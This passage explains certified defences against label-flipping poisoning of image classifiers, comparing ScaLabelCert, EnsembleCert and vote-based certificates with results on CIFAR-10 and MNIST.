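ScaLabelCert scores each label by its contribution to the current prediction, which is negative if the label opposes it, and flips the highest scores first, as in the ranking described earlier. The prediction changes once the flipped scores add up to more than half of the total. Suppose the scores are

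4, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, −1, −1

The total is 16, so the attacker needs scores that add up to more than 8. The two largest add up to only 7, so no two flips are enough, but the three largest add up to 10. The certificate is therefore exactly two flips.

For a single model with several classes, the method calculates how much each flip could reduce the lead over one rival class, sorts the flips by this amount, and repeats the process for every rival. The smallest number of flips found for any rival is again exact. The sorting also works for networks trained on squared error with a penalty on the weights, because their predictions are linear in the labels too. This version works without a small C but requires the similarities between all pairs of training examples, which took too much computation for all of CIFAR-10 at once.

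### Exact certificates inside a vote

Levine and Feizi's certificate assumes that one flip is enough to change a model's vote. EnsembleCert, the other method in the same study, calculates how many flips it takes to change each model's vote to each other class. In the 70–30 example, suppose changing any of the 70 models' votes takes at least three flips and ties favour the original class. The attacker must change 21 votes, which takes at least 63 flips, so the certificate rises from 20 flips to 62.

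With more than two classes, the attacker can move a vote from the leading class to the challenger, which reduces the lead by two, or to a third class, which reduces it by only one but may take fewer flips. Finding the combination that needs the fewest flips is a form of the knapsack problem, which EnsembleCert solves in time proportional to the square of the number of parts. In this setting, ScaLabelCert can give only upper and lower limits on the number of flips needed to switch each model to a particular class, but these limits led to almost the same final certificate.

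The results suggest that a defender may not need many parts if each model is already robust. For networks trained on squared error with a heavy penalty, the median certificate on CIFAR-10 was 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, it was 356 flips with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. With a light penalty, more parts gave larger certificates.

The improvement from 173 to 219 applies to one kind of heavily penalized model and does not show that 10 parts are better than 1,000 in general. Levine and Feizi had reached a median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts and different models. Their median also covered all test images, while the newer one covers only correctly classified images, which makes a high figure easier to reach.

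Sometimes it was best not to split the training data at all. On the digits 1 and 7, a single model had a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a number of flips where the best vote's was zero. On CIFAR-10, a single model with a very small C could certify some predictions against 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. A vote of 1,000 models cannot certify a prediction against more than 500 flips if one flip is assumed to be enough to change a model's vote.

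Certifying one CIFAR-10 test image took about 5 seconds on average with 50 parts and almost 2 minutes with 500. On MNIST, the times ranged from 8 seconds to about 4 minutes. At 5 seconds each, 10,000 test images would take about 14 hours if processed one after another.

ScaLabelCert's certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. In these tests, those networks took as input features that an ordinary network had learned without labels. For ordinary finite networks, the researchers combined EnsembleCert with a looser method that limits how far the weights can move during training. They tried this only on CIFAR-10 with a few parts, because it required a lot of computation.

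### Certified limits and known attacks

A certificate gives a lower limit on a classifier's worst-case accuracy under attack, and a known attack gives an upper limit. Rosenfeld and colleagues measured both limits for their smoothed classifier, using an attack that flipped the labels with the largest weights for each test image. On the digits 1 and 7, the limits were less than 10 percentage points apart, so a better attack or proof could not change either limit much.

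Comparisons between different models are harder to interpret. At 100 flips, the undefended digit classifier kept 91.6% accuracy under attack, slightly more than the 89.2% that smoothing could certify. But Rosenfeld and colleagues call their attack rudimentary, and a stronger one could lower the undefended model's accuracy. No attack of 100 flips can push the smoothed classifier below 89.2%, so the higher figure does not make the undefended model safer.

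Most attacks in the experiments described earlier also flip far more labels than the certificates cover. Researchers typically flipped 10% to 30% of the labels, and the FLIP attack on CIFAR-10 changed 3%. A median certificate of 0.8% does not show whether such attacks would succeed against a vote. Certifying 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels with Levine and Feizi's method would take at least 10,000 parts with five images in each, so each model could learn from at most five of the ten classes.

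An attack on a small group can use fewer flips than a classifier is certified to withstand. If a group makes up 0.7% of the CIFAR-10 training images, it has 350 members, and flipping two thirds of their labels takes about 233 flips. That is well below the median certificate of 392 flips, but that certificate covers only half of the test images, and the group's test images could all be in the other half. A defender would have to calculate certified accuracy separately for each group to know whether it is protected.
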